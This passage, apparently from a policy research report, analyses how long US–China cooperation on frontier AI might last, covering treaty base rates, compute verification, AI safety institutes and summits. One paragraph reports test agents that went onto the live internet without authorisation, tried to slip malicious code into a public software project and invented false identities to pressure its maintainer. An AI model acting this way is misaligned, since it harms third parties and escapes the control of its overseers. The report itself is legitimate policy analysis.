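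Writers can also over-sample failures. The previous section's comparison of ten failed and lasting agreements contained six failures because its cases were chosen to explain failure, so its 60 per cent failure rate is not a base rate. A forecaster can avoid this problem by defining the class of cases before looking at how they ended. For example, the class could be every arms agreement between the two governments that entered into force after 1960.

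Attempts that never led to a treaty in force don't affect the chance that an agreement lasts once it is in force, but omitting them inflates the chance that governments reach an agreement and keep it. Besides the six nuclear treaties, the superpowers signed SALT II and START II, neither of which took effect. Six of the eight signed treaties, or 75 per cent, therefore took effect, and multiplying this by the ten-year survival rate of 56 per cent gives 42 per cent. Adding the Baruch Plan and the three failed rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons lowers the share to six in twelve and the result to 28 per cent. Even 28 per cent is too high, because the count omits proposals that governments dropped before talks began, and historians have no complete list of those.

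### Easy promises and bad years

Agreements that require states to do only what they already intended to do raise the survival rate of any reference class that includes them. Koremenos points out that the United States joined the convention against racial discrimination indefinitely, although the convention required little change, while the temporary coffee agreements required more.

To illustrate the size of this effect, suppose three-quarters of agreements require little and have a hazard of 1 per cent a year, while the rest require real sacrifices and have a hazard of 8 per cent. After ten years, 79 per cent of all agreements will have survived, but only 45 per cent of the demanding ones. A forecaster who applied the overall rate to a binding limit on frontier AI would overstate its chances by 34 percentage points. The error grows with time because the demanding agreements fall from a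 quarter of the total at the start to about 14 per cent of the survivors after ten years.

Treaties also fail in clusters when relations sour. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit* finds that withdrawals peaked during global upheavals such as decolonisation and the end of the Cold War. The thirteen agreements in the table show the same pattern. Four of their eight endings have come since the start of 2019, in only 54 of the 431 treaty-years. The hazard in that period was 7.4 per cent a year, compared with 1.1 per cent before it. Ten-year survival is 48 per cent at the recent rate and 90 per cent at the earlier one. (Choosing 2019 as the dividing line after seeing the endings exaggerates the contrast.)

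Clustering makes every estimate less certain, because four treaties that fail because of the same dispute provide much less information than four that fail for unrelated reasons. It can also bias the estimate in either direction. A forecaster who relies on calm decades will be too optimistic about a hostile one, and one who relies on the years since 2019 will be too pessimistic if relations improve.

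Shared causes of failure also weaken the protection that several agreements seem to offer. If two US–China channels each have an 80 per cent chance of surviving and fail independently, the chance that at least one survives is 96 per cent. If any crisis that ended one would also end the other, that chance is still 80 per cent.

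## How closely does frontier AI resemble the historical cases?

The lowest level of cooperation on frontier AI resembles the Cold War hotline fairly well, but no past treaty closely matches the highest level. Inspectors could count AI chips more easily than many weapons materials because so few companies make the chips. But only months separate the American and Chinese frontiers, whereas some past violations stayed hidden for years. Developers also need less computing power each year to reach a given level of ability. Forecasters can use these comparisons to choose a starting point within the wide range of historical survival rates.

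### How large is the prize for cheating?

A secret AI programme could matter more than the Krasnoyarsk radar or the illegal CFC-11 production did if it let one government overtake the other. Whether it could do that depends partly on how far apart the two governments are in AI now.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single index. The gap ranged from four to 14 months in its data, which run to December 2025. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. By contrast, Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March. The Metaculus forecasters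 also gave a low estimate, expecting a lead of about two months at the start of 2027. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the gap could reach nine months.

The choice of test explains part of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and which include the best-known Chinese models. The open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks but 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the private results are probably the better guide. Results also vary by task. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published.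 But British and American government testers found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A lead of four to nine months fits most of this evidence.

A lead in months can also shrink while the gap in ability stays the same. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier rose by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index. At that pace, an 8-point gap equals about seven months. But Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by 8 points and only four months. The frontier has apparently sped up, so each month of lead now represents more ability.

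The current gap between American and Chinese models may be the wrong measure for judging an agreement to slow down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate the capabilities China develops itself from those it derives from the United States, for example through smuggled chips or distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If a large share comes from the United States, an American slowdown would slow China as well, and a Chinese government that cheated would gain less than today's gap suggests.

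A lead of a few months would be a modest advantage if it did not grow. It could grow quickly if AI systems did most AI research, because the leader's models would speed up work on their successors. In September 2026, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. As in the repeated game, a larger gain from cheating would leave less time to detect it.

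The US and Chinese governments may not value artificial general intelligence equally. Kyle Chan told a US congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for it, but want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, education and other sectors. A government with that goal has less reason to train one enormous model in secret. But Chan added that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for offence as well as defence, and leaders in Beijing could change their minds if an American breakthrough convinced them that frontier AI was decisive.

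### How many companies would have to obey?

The Cold War treaties limited missiles that governments owned, but private companies build frontier AI, so a government that signs a limit has to enforce it on its own companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China.

Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that regulators could concentrate on the 5 to 10 biggest companies in the world, because nobody else can afford the hardware for the very largest training runs. Many steps in the supply chain for AI chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each type of equipment on the international control list for nuclear exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. In this respect AI looks more like CFCs, which a few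 large companies produced, than like biological research, which takes place in tens of thousands of laboratories.

Private ownership can also make a violation easier to correct, as China's prosecution of the CFC-11 offenders showed. A government would find it harder to prosecute a national champion if the army wanted to use the company's secret model.

Open-weight models add a problem that nuclear treaties never had. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), no government can recall the copies. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* estimates that such models lag behind closed ones by at most 18 months, which is short compared with the life of a treaty. An agreement to keep a dangerous ability away from terrorists would therefore fail soon after the first company published a model that had it.

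Downloadable models do less to undermine a limit on training new models, because a downloaded model has already been trained. Running a large model also still requires hardware. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up about 1,400 gigabytes, so holding it in memory would take 18 Nvidia H100 chips.

### A civilian technology that keeps changing

Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to fall into their "dead zone", and China's plan to spread AI through its whole economy makes that more likely. An agreement can partly avoid the need to tell military from civilian uses by limiting the size of training runs, whatever their purpose. Inspectors would then look for very large computations without having to judge whether a model was meant for hospitals or the army.

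Agreement about the danger of AI is weaker than it was for ozone depletion or nuclear weapons. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, a large minority (38 per cent) put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Research flights had linked CFCs to the ozone hole before governments agreed on a full ban, and Hiroshima had shown what an atomic bomb could do. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) reported that both countries kept racing to build stronger models as debate about AI's risks revived in September 2026.

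AI also changes much faster than missiles did. Suppose that in March 2023 governments had banned any model that took more computing power to train than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, took a fifth as much computing power as GPT-4, yet it scored 19 points higher on the index. In less than three years, the ban would have allowed a model far stronger than GPT-4.

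The Montreal Protocol let its members respond to new knowledge by voting to tighten limits without ratification, and the result bound even members that voted against it. An AI agreement could also allow tighter limits without ratification. But an agreement between two rival governments could not bind one that voted against a change, because either government could block the change.

### What would verifying a limit involve?

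*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the fullest public plan for a verified limit on AI training. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. This limit is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, already exceeded it with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

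Inspectors would first have to know where the chips are. They could track new chips from the few factories that make them. To find existing ones, governments would combine sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Scher and colleagues do not think voluntary declarations would be enough, because each government would assume the other was hiding chips. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

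A rough calculation shows why they chose such a small number, and why it would not stay safe for long. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Running at half that speed, 16 of them would need

10^24 ÷ (16 × 0.5 × 10^15) ≈ 1.25 × 10^8 seconds,

or about four years, to reach the banned level. But better methods have cut the computation needed for a given ability to about a third each year. After three years of such progress, the same 16 chips could match that ability in under two months. This is why the plan also bans research into more efficient training, which is harder to police than hardware.

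Next, inspectors would visit data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as possible now, although they require many staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, combines visits with records of nuclear material, cameras, satellite images and environmental samples. Most of these methods have an equivalent for AI, but sampling does not, because a hidden data centre leaves no radioactive traces.

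The hardest technical task is finding out what the chips are doing. A data centre can use the same chips to train a new model or to run an existing one for customers. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuous physical access at first, and later building tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips. Remote attestation, in which a chip provides cryptographic evidence of the work it is doing, is still at an early stage. Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because in some kinds of training a model generates huge numbers of answers and learns from the best ones, and much of that work looks like serving customers.

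*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a violator that develops new methods on a small secret cluster and then uses them in a large training run at a declared, monitored site. Inspectors who reviewed the methods and data of declared runs might notice techniques that nobody was supposed to be developing. Scher and colleagues also propose interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI.

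| Task | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Count new chips | A supply chain with few companies | An international register |
| Find existing chips | Sales records, intelligence, data on electricity use | Confidence that none are hidden |
| Inspect data centres | Methods for periodic visits | Continuous coverage; proven ways to catch active deception |
| Tell training from ordinary use | Physical access, if governments allow it | Tamper-resistant monitoring on chips; reliable remote checks |
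| Police research | Interviews, whistleblowers, review of training data | A dependable way to find work on secret clusters |

Technical studies tend to leave out the political side of the problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce limits on hardware, sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections. Yet Coe and Vaynman's trade-off would lead us to expect these objections. Inspectors with continuous access to a data centre could learn how its owner protects valuable models, and perhaps how to steal them.

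Verification also has to be fast. Some arms control violations went undetected or unanswered for a decade or more, but a government cheating on an AI agreement might need only months. Scher and colleagues concede that leaving existing chips in place could let a government break out quickly. If countries dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but everyone would lose useful AI services in the meantime.

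### Which safety research can rivals share?

Governments give up less by cooperating on research than by accepting a limit, but joint research can still help a rival. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) consider four dangers: joint work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give the rival an opening for sabotage. They weigh these dangers in four areas of research and find two areas better suited to cooperation.

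One area is research on verification. A method for proving how much computing power a training run used does not make any model more capable. A rival could still hide a back door in a jointly built tool and later use it to fake compliance. To reduce this risk, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws. The other area is shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, which mostly record what both sides already know.

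Shared infrastructure and joint evaluations are riskier. Computers that run safety experiments can also train better models. Evaluators testing for dangerous abilities try to draw out a model's best performance, and their techniques can improve a rival's models too. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" greatly improved results on many tasks. Tests for false or biased answers reveal much less. Joint tests of frontier models, which the level 2 forecast question requires, therefore belong to the more difficult half of the research agenda. The assessment rests on expert judgement and does not compare the benefits of each area, so we cannot use it to predict which projects governments will choose.

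The history of nuclear safety suggests a similar distinction. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (Ding, 2024) examines when the United States shared safety and security technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to Hatz's summary, whether it did so depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other.

Permissive action links prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s they were simple enough for American officials to explain the basic design to the Soviet Union without revealing anything about the weapons. Both governments benefited if the other's bombs were harder to misuse. More complex safety systems require specialists from both sides to work together closely, and each side may reveal sensitive details in the process. American and Russian laboratories worked together in this way for years after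 the Cold War to secure nuclear material. A similar exchange with Chinese laboratories began in the mid-1990s but collapsed after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing warhead designs.

A form for reporting AI incidents resembles an early permissive action link because one government can quickly explain it to another. A technique for controlling a frontier model is more like the later links if it depends on how the company trained that model. The United States and China could probably share a reporting form now, but sharing that kind of control technique would require more trust than they have.

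### The case for and against the nuclear analogy

The argument for comparing AI with nuclear technology rests mainly on hardware. Belfield points out that frontier training needs expensive, visible buildings and a steady supply of scarce chips, which governments could track much as they track uranium. Mauricio Baker, in a 2023 study of nuclear verification, concluded that the challenges of verification for AI could be manageable if governments concentrated on chips and prepared verification methods early. Both technologies also have civilian and military uses and could cause harm on a global scale.

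Critics reply that a nuclear weapon is one kind of weapon, while AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity. AI software is easy to copy, private companies lead its development, and its progress is hard to predict. Many of the 43 works that Hatz reviewed also express doubt that an "IAEA for AI" would work, partly because the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules.

Hatz answers that comparing AI to nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ. People can use the comparison to borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from past mistakes and discuss bold proposals more easily. For instance, the failure of the Baruch Plan is a reason to avoid an AI agreement that would lock in one country's lead. This justifies the analogy well for people who design agreements, but less well for forecasters. They want to apply the survival rate of nuclear treaties to AI, which makes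 sense only if the conditions that kept those treaties in force are also present.

Some of those conditions hold for now. Belfield accepts that the nuclear comparison would weaken if larger training runs stopped bringing large improvements, if better algorithms greatly reduced the need for chips, or if developers could spread a training run over many sites. Better algorithms are already reducing the computing power needed to reach any given level of ability, though training frontier models still takes huge data centres. The comparison is therefore most useful for an agreement that starts soon and limits the largest training runs, and it becomes less reliable the longer the agreement has to last.

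Frontier AI also differs from the historical cases in the number of leading powers. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a joint American and Chinese pause. China, which was not a party to the INF Treaty, put strain on it only after decades. An AI limit between two countries could face the same problem before its first review.

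### Which past case fits each level?

No single precedent covers AI cooperation as a whole, because each level requires governments to give up something different. The closest cases for the first two levels are mostly technical arrangements that required little sacrifice. The cases for the upper levels are agreements in which governments could gain by cheating, and AI would probably be harder to control than most of what those agreements restricted.

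| Level | Closest precedents | Why they fit | How AI differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Talks and incident channels | The hotline for the line itself; US–China military talks for regular dialogue; disease reporting for admitting accidents | A line costs little to keep, talks are easy to cancel, and bad news is embarrassing | An accident inside a laboratory may leave no trace abroad, so a government can more easily stay silent |
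| 2. Shared testing and research | The influenza network for routine methods; the Joint Verification Experiment for verification research; withheld H7N9 samples for tests of dangerous abilities | Specialists share what helps their own work and reveals little | Methods for drawing out a model's abilities can directly strengthen a rival |
| 3. Pledges without inspection | The 2015 US–China cyber accord; the Biological Weapons Convention | Violations are hard to prove, and neither side needs to leave in order to cheat | Private companies do most of the work, so a government may not know of every violation |
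| 4. Binding limits with verification | The INF Treaty and New START for inspections; the Washington Naval Treaty for a limit on relative strength; the Montreal Protocol for adjustable rules | Inspectors can count large, expensive hardware at a limited number of sites | The limit loses force each year as training becomes more efficient, and a few months of cheating could matter |

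## What do AI safety institutes and summits show so far?

Governments have cooperated on frontier AI for about three years, which is too short to establish a base rate but long enough to compare what they promised with what they did. All ten governments that set up a network of testing bodies in November 2024 still belong to it, although President Trump, who took office two months later, has shown little interest in its original purpose. China has never been a member. Since 2024, AI summit agreements have drawn more signatures but included fewer promises that anyone could check.

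A government's action helps predict whether cooperation will last if governments that intend to keep cooperating take that action more often than governments that don't. Suppose 90 per cent of willing governments would sign a summit declaration, and so would 80 per cent of unwilling ones. A signature then multiplies the odds of lasting cooperation by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. If 60 per cent of willing governments would run joint tests every year, but only 10 per cent of unwilling ones would, a record of yearly tests multiplies the odds by six. These percentages are invented, but yearly tests are probably stronger evidence than signatures in practice too, because a testing programme requires money, staff and some loss of secrecy.

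### The Network from San Francisco to Seoul

The Network grew out of the Seoul summit of May 2024, where ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent on AI safety science. Germany and Italy signed but did not become members, and Kenya joined instead, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by CSIS, an American think tank. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They first met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, where they issued a mission statement describing the members as technical organisations (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

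At the launch, NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute, announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as faked images. The American share was to come through USAID, the foreign aid agency, which the new administration began to dismantle two months later.

The names changed soon afterwards. In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presented it as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the Network took its present name that December, and Britain became its coordinator. By November 2026 the American centre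 had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following Trump's order on terminology.

The first renaming of the American institute was not a withdrawal from international work. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that a draft of the announcement left the institute with largely the same duties, including its international work. Six months later, CAISI hosted the Network's meeting in San Diego.

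The centre's priorities did change. Wählisch (2026) notes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the centre's new mission gave more weight to national security and American competitiveness. After the San Diego meeting, NIST (2026) wrote that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions.

No member has left so far. Ten members over two years make 20 member-years without an exit, so the rule of three (3 divided by 20) gives an upper limit of 15 per cent a year on each member's chance of leaving. At that rate, a member would have only a 44 per cent chance of still belonging after five years, so the lack of exits is weak evidence that members will stay. The Network also survived a change of government in the country that launched it, which is more informative because such changes helped to start and then to end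 the talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons.

### What have the joint tests produced?

The Network has run at least three joint testing exercises. In the first, completed by November 2024, American, British and Singaporean specialists tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, use of several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text. They found that small differences in how each team ran a test could change the model's score.

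Singapore led the second exercise, in early 2025. The teams put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages. The models' safeguards and the reliability of the automated graders both varied between languages.

The third exercise covered AI agents, which can plan a task and use software tools to carry it out. Britain, Singapore and Japan led it, according to the Network's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (NAAIMES, 2025). The teams looked at fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. Because agent testing was so new, they focused more on problems of method than on how well each model did.

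All three exercises therefore produced more knowledge about testing than warnings about particular models. The published reports on the second and third exercises list nine of the ten members as participants, all but the United States. American officials kept attending meetings but apparently stopped joining the shared work, a change that the membership list doesn't show.

The Network's members next completed guidance on testing, around the time of their July 2026 meeting in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) explains how to run automated tests of a model's abilities, in which software (often another language model) grades the answers. It tells evaluators to define what they are measuring, avoid tests on which all the best models already score highly, and compare a sample of the automatic grades with human judgements. It also covers how to draw out a model's best performance.

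The document leaves out the subjects closest to the dangers that worry governments: attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise could not. It also does not discuss how to interpret results, and it mostly refers readers elsewhere for advice on agents. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that further guidance will focus particularly on agents.

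Anyone can download the document, including evaluators in China, so members included only what they are content for a rival to read. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute similarly advises evaluators to be as open as possible about their purpose and methods but to withhold material such as test questions on biological weapons. The Network's publications therefore cannot show how much members tell one another in private.

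The best public example of shared testing is probably the British and American assessment of Kimi K3's cyber abilities. The two governments published a joint finding about a dangerous capability in a current model. But Kimi K3 is a Chinese open-weight model, so the testers needed nobody's permission and exposed no secrets of British or American companies. Strategic competition encourages allies to cooperate in this way when the subject is a rival.

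### Who would China send?

Before the Network's first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) discussed whether it should include China. Around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025, China launched its counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The association links universities, laboratories and state-backed research bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. It mainly represents China in international discussions and has no central testing staff comparable to Britain's.

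The Cyberspace Administration of China is the body that can hold back a Chinese model. Companies must pass its security assessment and register before they offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. An American testing body that wanted a Chinese partner would therefore have to choose between scientists who cannot compel companies and a regulator that also enforces political censorship. Neither matches an institute like Britain's, so joint testing is harder to arrange even if both governments want it.

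China has also begun to recruit testing partners. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that in July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation methods and benchmarks. If that initiative attracts members, there could be two sets of test methods whose results are hard to compare.

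### Testing by permission

Britain's institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute relies on the goodwill of the leading laboratories. It has still found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before their release.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute new models until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models (also reported in Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). Anthropic did not share its Mythos 5.1 model. *OpenAI and Anthropic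 could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month the company had not submitted a model to the institute.

The White House dropped the request after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) called this a sign that the US had softened its position on international safety work.

This episode suggests a rough upper limit on cooperation between rivals. Britain is a close American ally with an institute that the companies value, and it still lost early access for more than two weeks because of one request from Washington. A Chinese tester would start with less trust and could expect longer interruptions. But access returned quickly compared with China's suspensions of military talks with the United States, which have lasted months or years.

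Dependence on goodwill can also affect what an institute reports. Wählisch points out that an institute may lose access to a company's next model if it criticises the company too strongly. Companies, meanwhile, can mention government testing in their publications without disclosing what the testers found.

Britain's institute has been franker about its own mistakes. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing acted without authorisation on the live internet. One tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented false identities to press the person in charge to accept it. The institute had given the agents internet access and was not watching them closely. It found the problem itself and published an account.

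A voluntary report of an embarrassing accident is encouraging, given that governments hid or delayed worse news in Aralsk and Wuhan. But this is one case, and it came from a research body whose job is to study such failures. A security agency or a company with a secret project would have stronger reasons to stay silent.

### A small American centre

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A director hired in April 2026 lost the post within days, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has run the centre since then, and the centre has stopped publishing its research.

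The centre may also be losing its independence. In October the administration planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics fear that politics could influence the centre's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it money and attention. In August the administration completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

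Congress may give the centre more money. In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year until 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it. An authorisation only permits spending, so the later appropriation is a better sign of whether the centre will get the money.

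The silence matters because the level 2 forecast is about whether American and Chinese government bodies will have *published* joint test results in two different years. If the American centre publishes nothing, the question will resolve "no" however much the two sides test in private.

### Four summits compared

The declarations from the four summits record what governments were willing to say together. Nawar's *Global AI governance at a crossroads* provides the counts for Paris and New Delhi.

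| Summit | Who signed | Main commitments | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Identify the risks of frontier AI together; support shared scientific research | Two editions of the International AI Safety Report, in January 2025 and February 2026 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement; China attended but did not sign. 16 companies, later 20, made separate pledges | Governments: work towards shared thresholds for severe risks. Companies: publish safety frameworks before the next summit | The Network began work. Governments agreed no thresholds in Paris. Twelve companies had published frameworks by March 2025, none of them Chinese |
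| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, including China, France and India; not the United States or the United Kingdom | Broad principles on inclusive and sustainable AI | Few promises that anyone could check |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries, including the United States and China | Voluntary cooperation on access, infrastructure and social inclusion | Too early to judge, and little to check |

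The companies' pledge in Seoul is the easiest to assess because it had a deadline and required a public document. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies that had published a framework. Most of the leading American companies complied, although several published only days before the Paris summit. The count measures only whether companies published a framework, not whether they follow it.

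Nawar argues that the United States refused to sign the Paris statement because it might have opened the way to international constraints, and signed the New Delhi one because it was voluntary. The British and American governments, however, said they refused in Paris because the statement lacked operational clarity and did too little about national security. If Nawar is right, an American signature suggests that a declaration demands very little.

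Older promises can also fade without anyone cancelling them. The G7, a group of rich democracies, has a voluntary scheme called the Hiroshima AI Process, under which companies report how they manage their models' risks. Officials updated it in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues found no reference to it in the texts G7 leaders adopted in June.

### The science report that began at Bletchley

The International AI Safety Report is the most durable result of the summits. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads about a hundred experts who summarise the evidence on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. More than thirty countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. The report does not recommend policies, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about policy to support it. The team published two shorter updates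 in the autumn of 2025 because a yearly report was too slow.

The United States supported the first edition of the International AI Safety Report but not the second. The second edition still appeared, with a Chinese nominee among its advisers, so this form of cooperation has survived the loss of its most powerful backer. It could survive because the report draws mainly on published research. An inspection scheme would not have survived in the same way, since an American exit would have removed most of what there was to inspect.

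### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

The United Nations has since created a scientific panel with a wider membership, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It has 40 members from all regions, and Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa are its co-chairs. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

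In its first report, presented in July 2026, the panel estimated that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. The two governments could therefore put about 90 per cent of that computing power under a shared limit.

Tanner and colleagues summarised a private meeting of specialists. Some of the specialists saw growing agreement about risks, partly because the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report had identified similar ones. This overlap is weaker evidence of consensus than it seems, because Bengio led one of these efforts and co-chaired the other.

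The panel presented its findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, the first AI meeting that all 193 UN members could attend on equal terms. More than 1,500 written submissions arrived beforehand. Governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, whereas most other groups ranked safety first. Future UN agreements could therefore give safety less priority, because a majority of governments may want cooperation on AI but care more about computers and training than about the dangers of frontier models.

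The mandates are narrow too. The panel and the dialogue cover only non-military uses of AI. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies, saying this would politicise the evidence. The panel has a three-year term, and the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027. If the dialogue ends after that session, a forecaster should count it as a planned expiry, as with START I, and not as a breakdown.

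A White House adviser represented the United States in Geneva and spoke about adoption and economic growth. China sent a much larger delegation to the AI for Good summit, which opened there on 7 July. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) describes the delegation's officials and executives promoting free Chinese models to ministers from Pakistan, Zambia and other countries.

### Rival groupings in Shanghai and Washington

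China has also founded an organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. The United States is not a member. Chinese officials describe WAICO as a way for countries to share innovation, and President Xi Jinping said it would help align rules and technical standards.

Kendra Schaefer, a China analyst, doubts that WAICO will have much influence until a broader range of countries joins. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' comments, she writes that China's earlier organisations for governing technology have not been very successful. She thinks WAICO's offer is more attractive, because many developing countries cannot afford the best American models.

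We may learn more about safety from Xi's speech at the same conference than from the organisation. According to Rebecca Arcesati, another contributor, the speech contained his first known public warning that AI specifically could escape human control. Xiaomeng Lu suggests that Chinese leaders take the safety of their models more seriously now that these are close to the frontier. Both are cautious about what will follow, and Lu notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models. Speeches are easy to make, but this warning was new for Xi, so it is more informative than a repeated slogan would be.

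The American counterpart, Pax Silica, is about supply chains. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Ten partners, including Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union, joined in June 2026, bringing the total to 24.

The State Department has offered three Pax Silica grants of between $1 million and $50 million for a system that would certify where shipments of chips and minerals come from and speed them through customs, starting in Panama. The system could supply part of the international chip register that a verified limit on AI would need. But it is meant to strengthen trade among partners, and China would have little reason to trust records that an American-led group controlled.

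Neither grouping has a programme for testing frontier models, so membership of either is poor evidence about safety cooperation. The two groupings also make it harder to build one institution that includes both leading powers, because each now has its own forum where it doesn't have to compromise with the other.

### When Washington cut off foreign users

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to shut down its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and every foreign user lost access, according to The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026). Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that the order came on 12 June and the models returned on 1 July.

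The timing was awkward for American diplomacy. G7 leaders met in France from 15 to 17 June and discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the best American models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind used the meeting to call for an American-led coalition to set international rules, and Canada agreed. On the day the summit ended, China's foreign minister invited all countries to join a new cooperation organisation.

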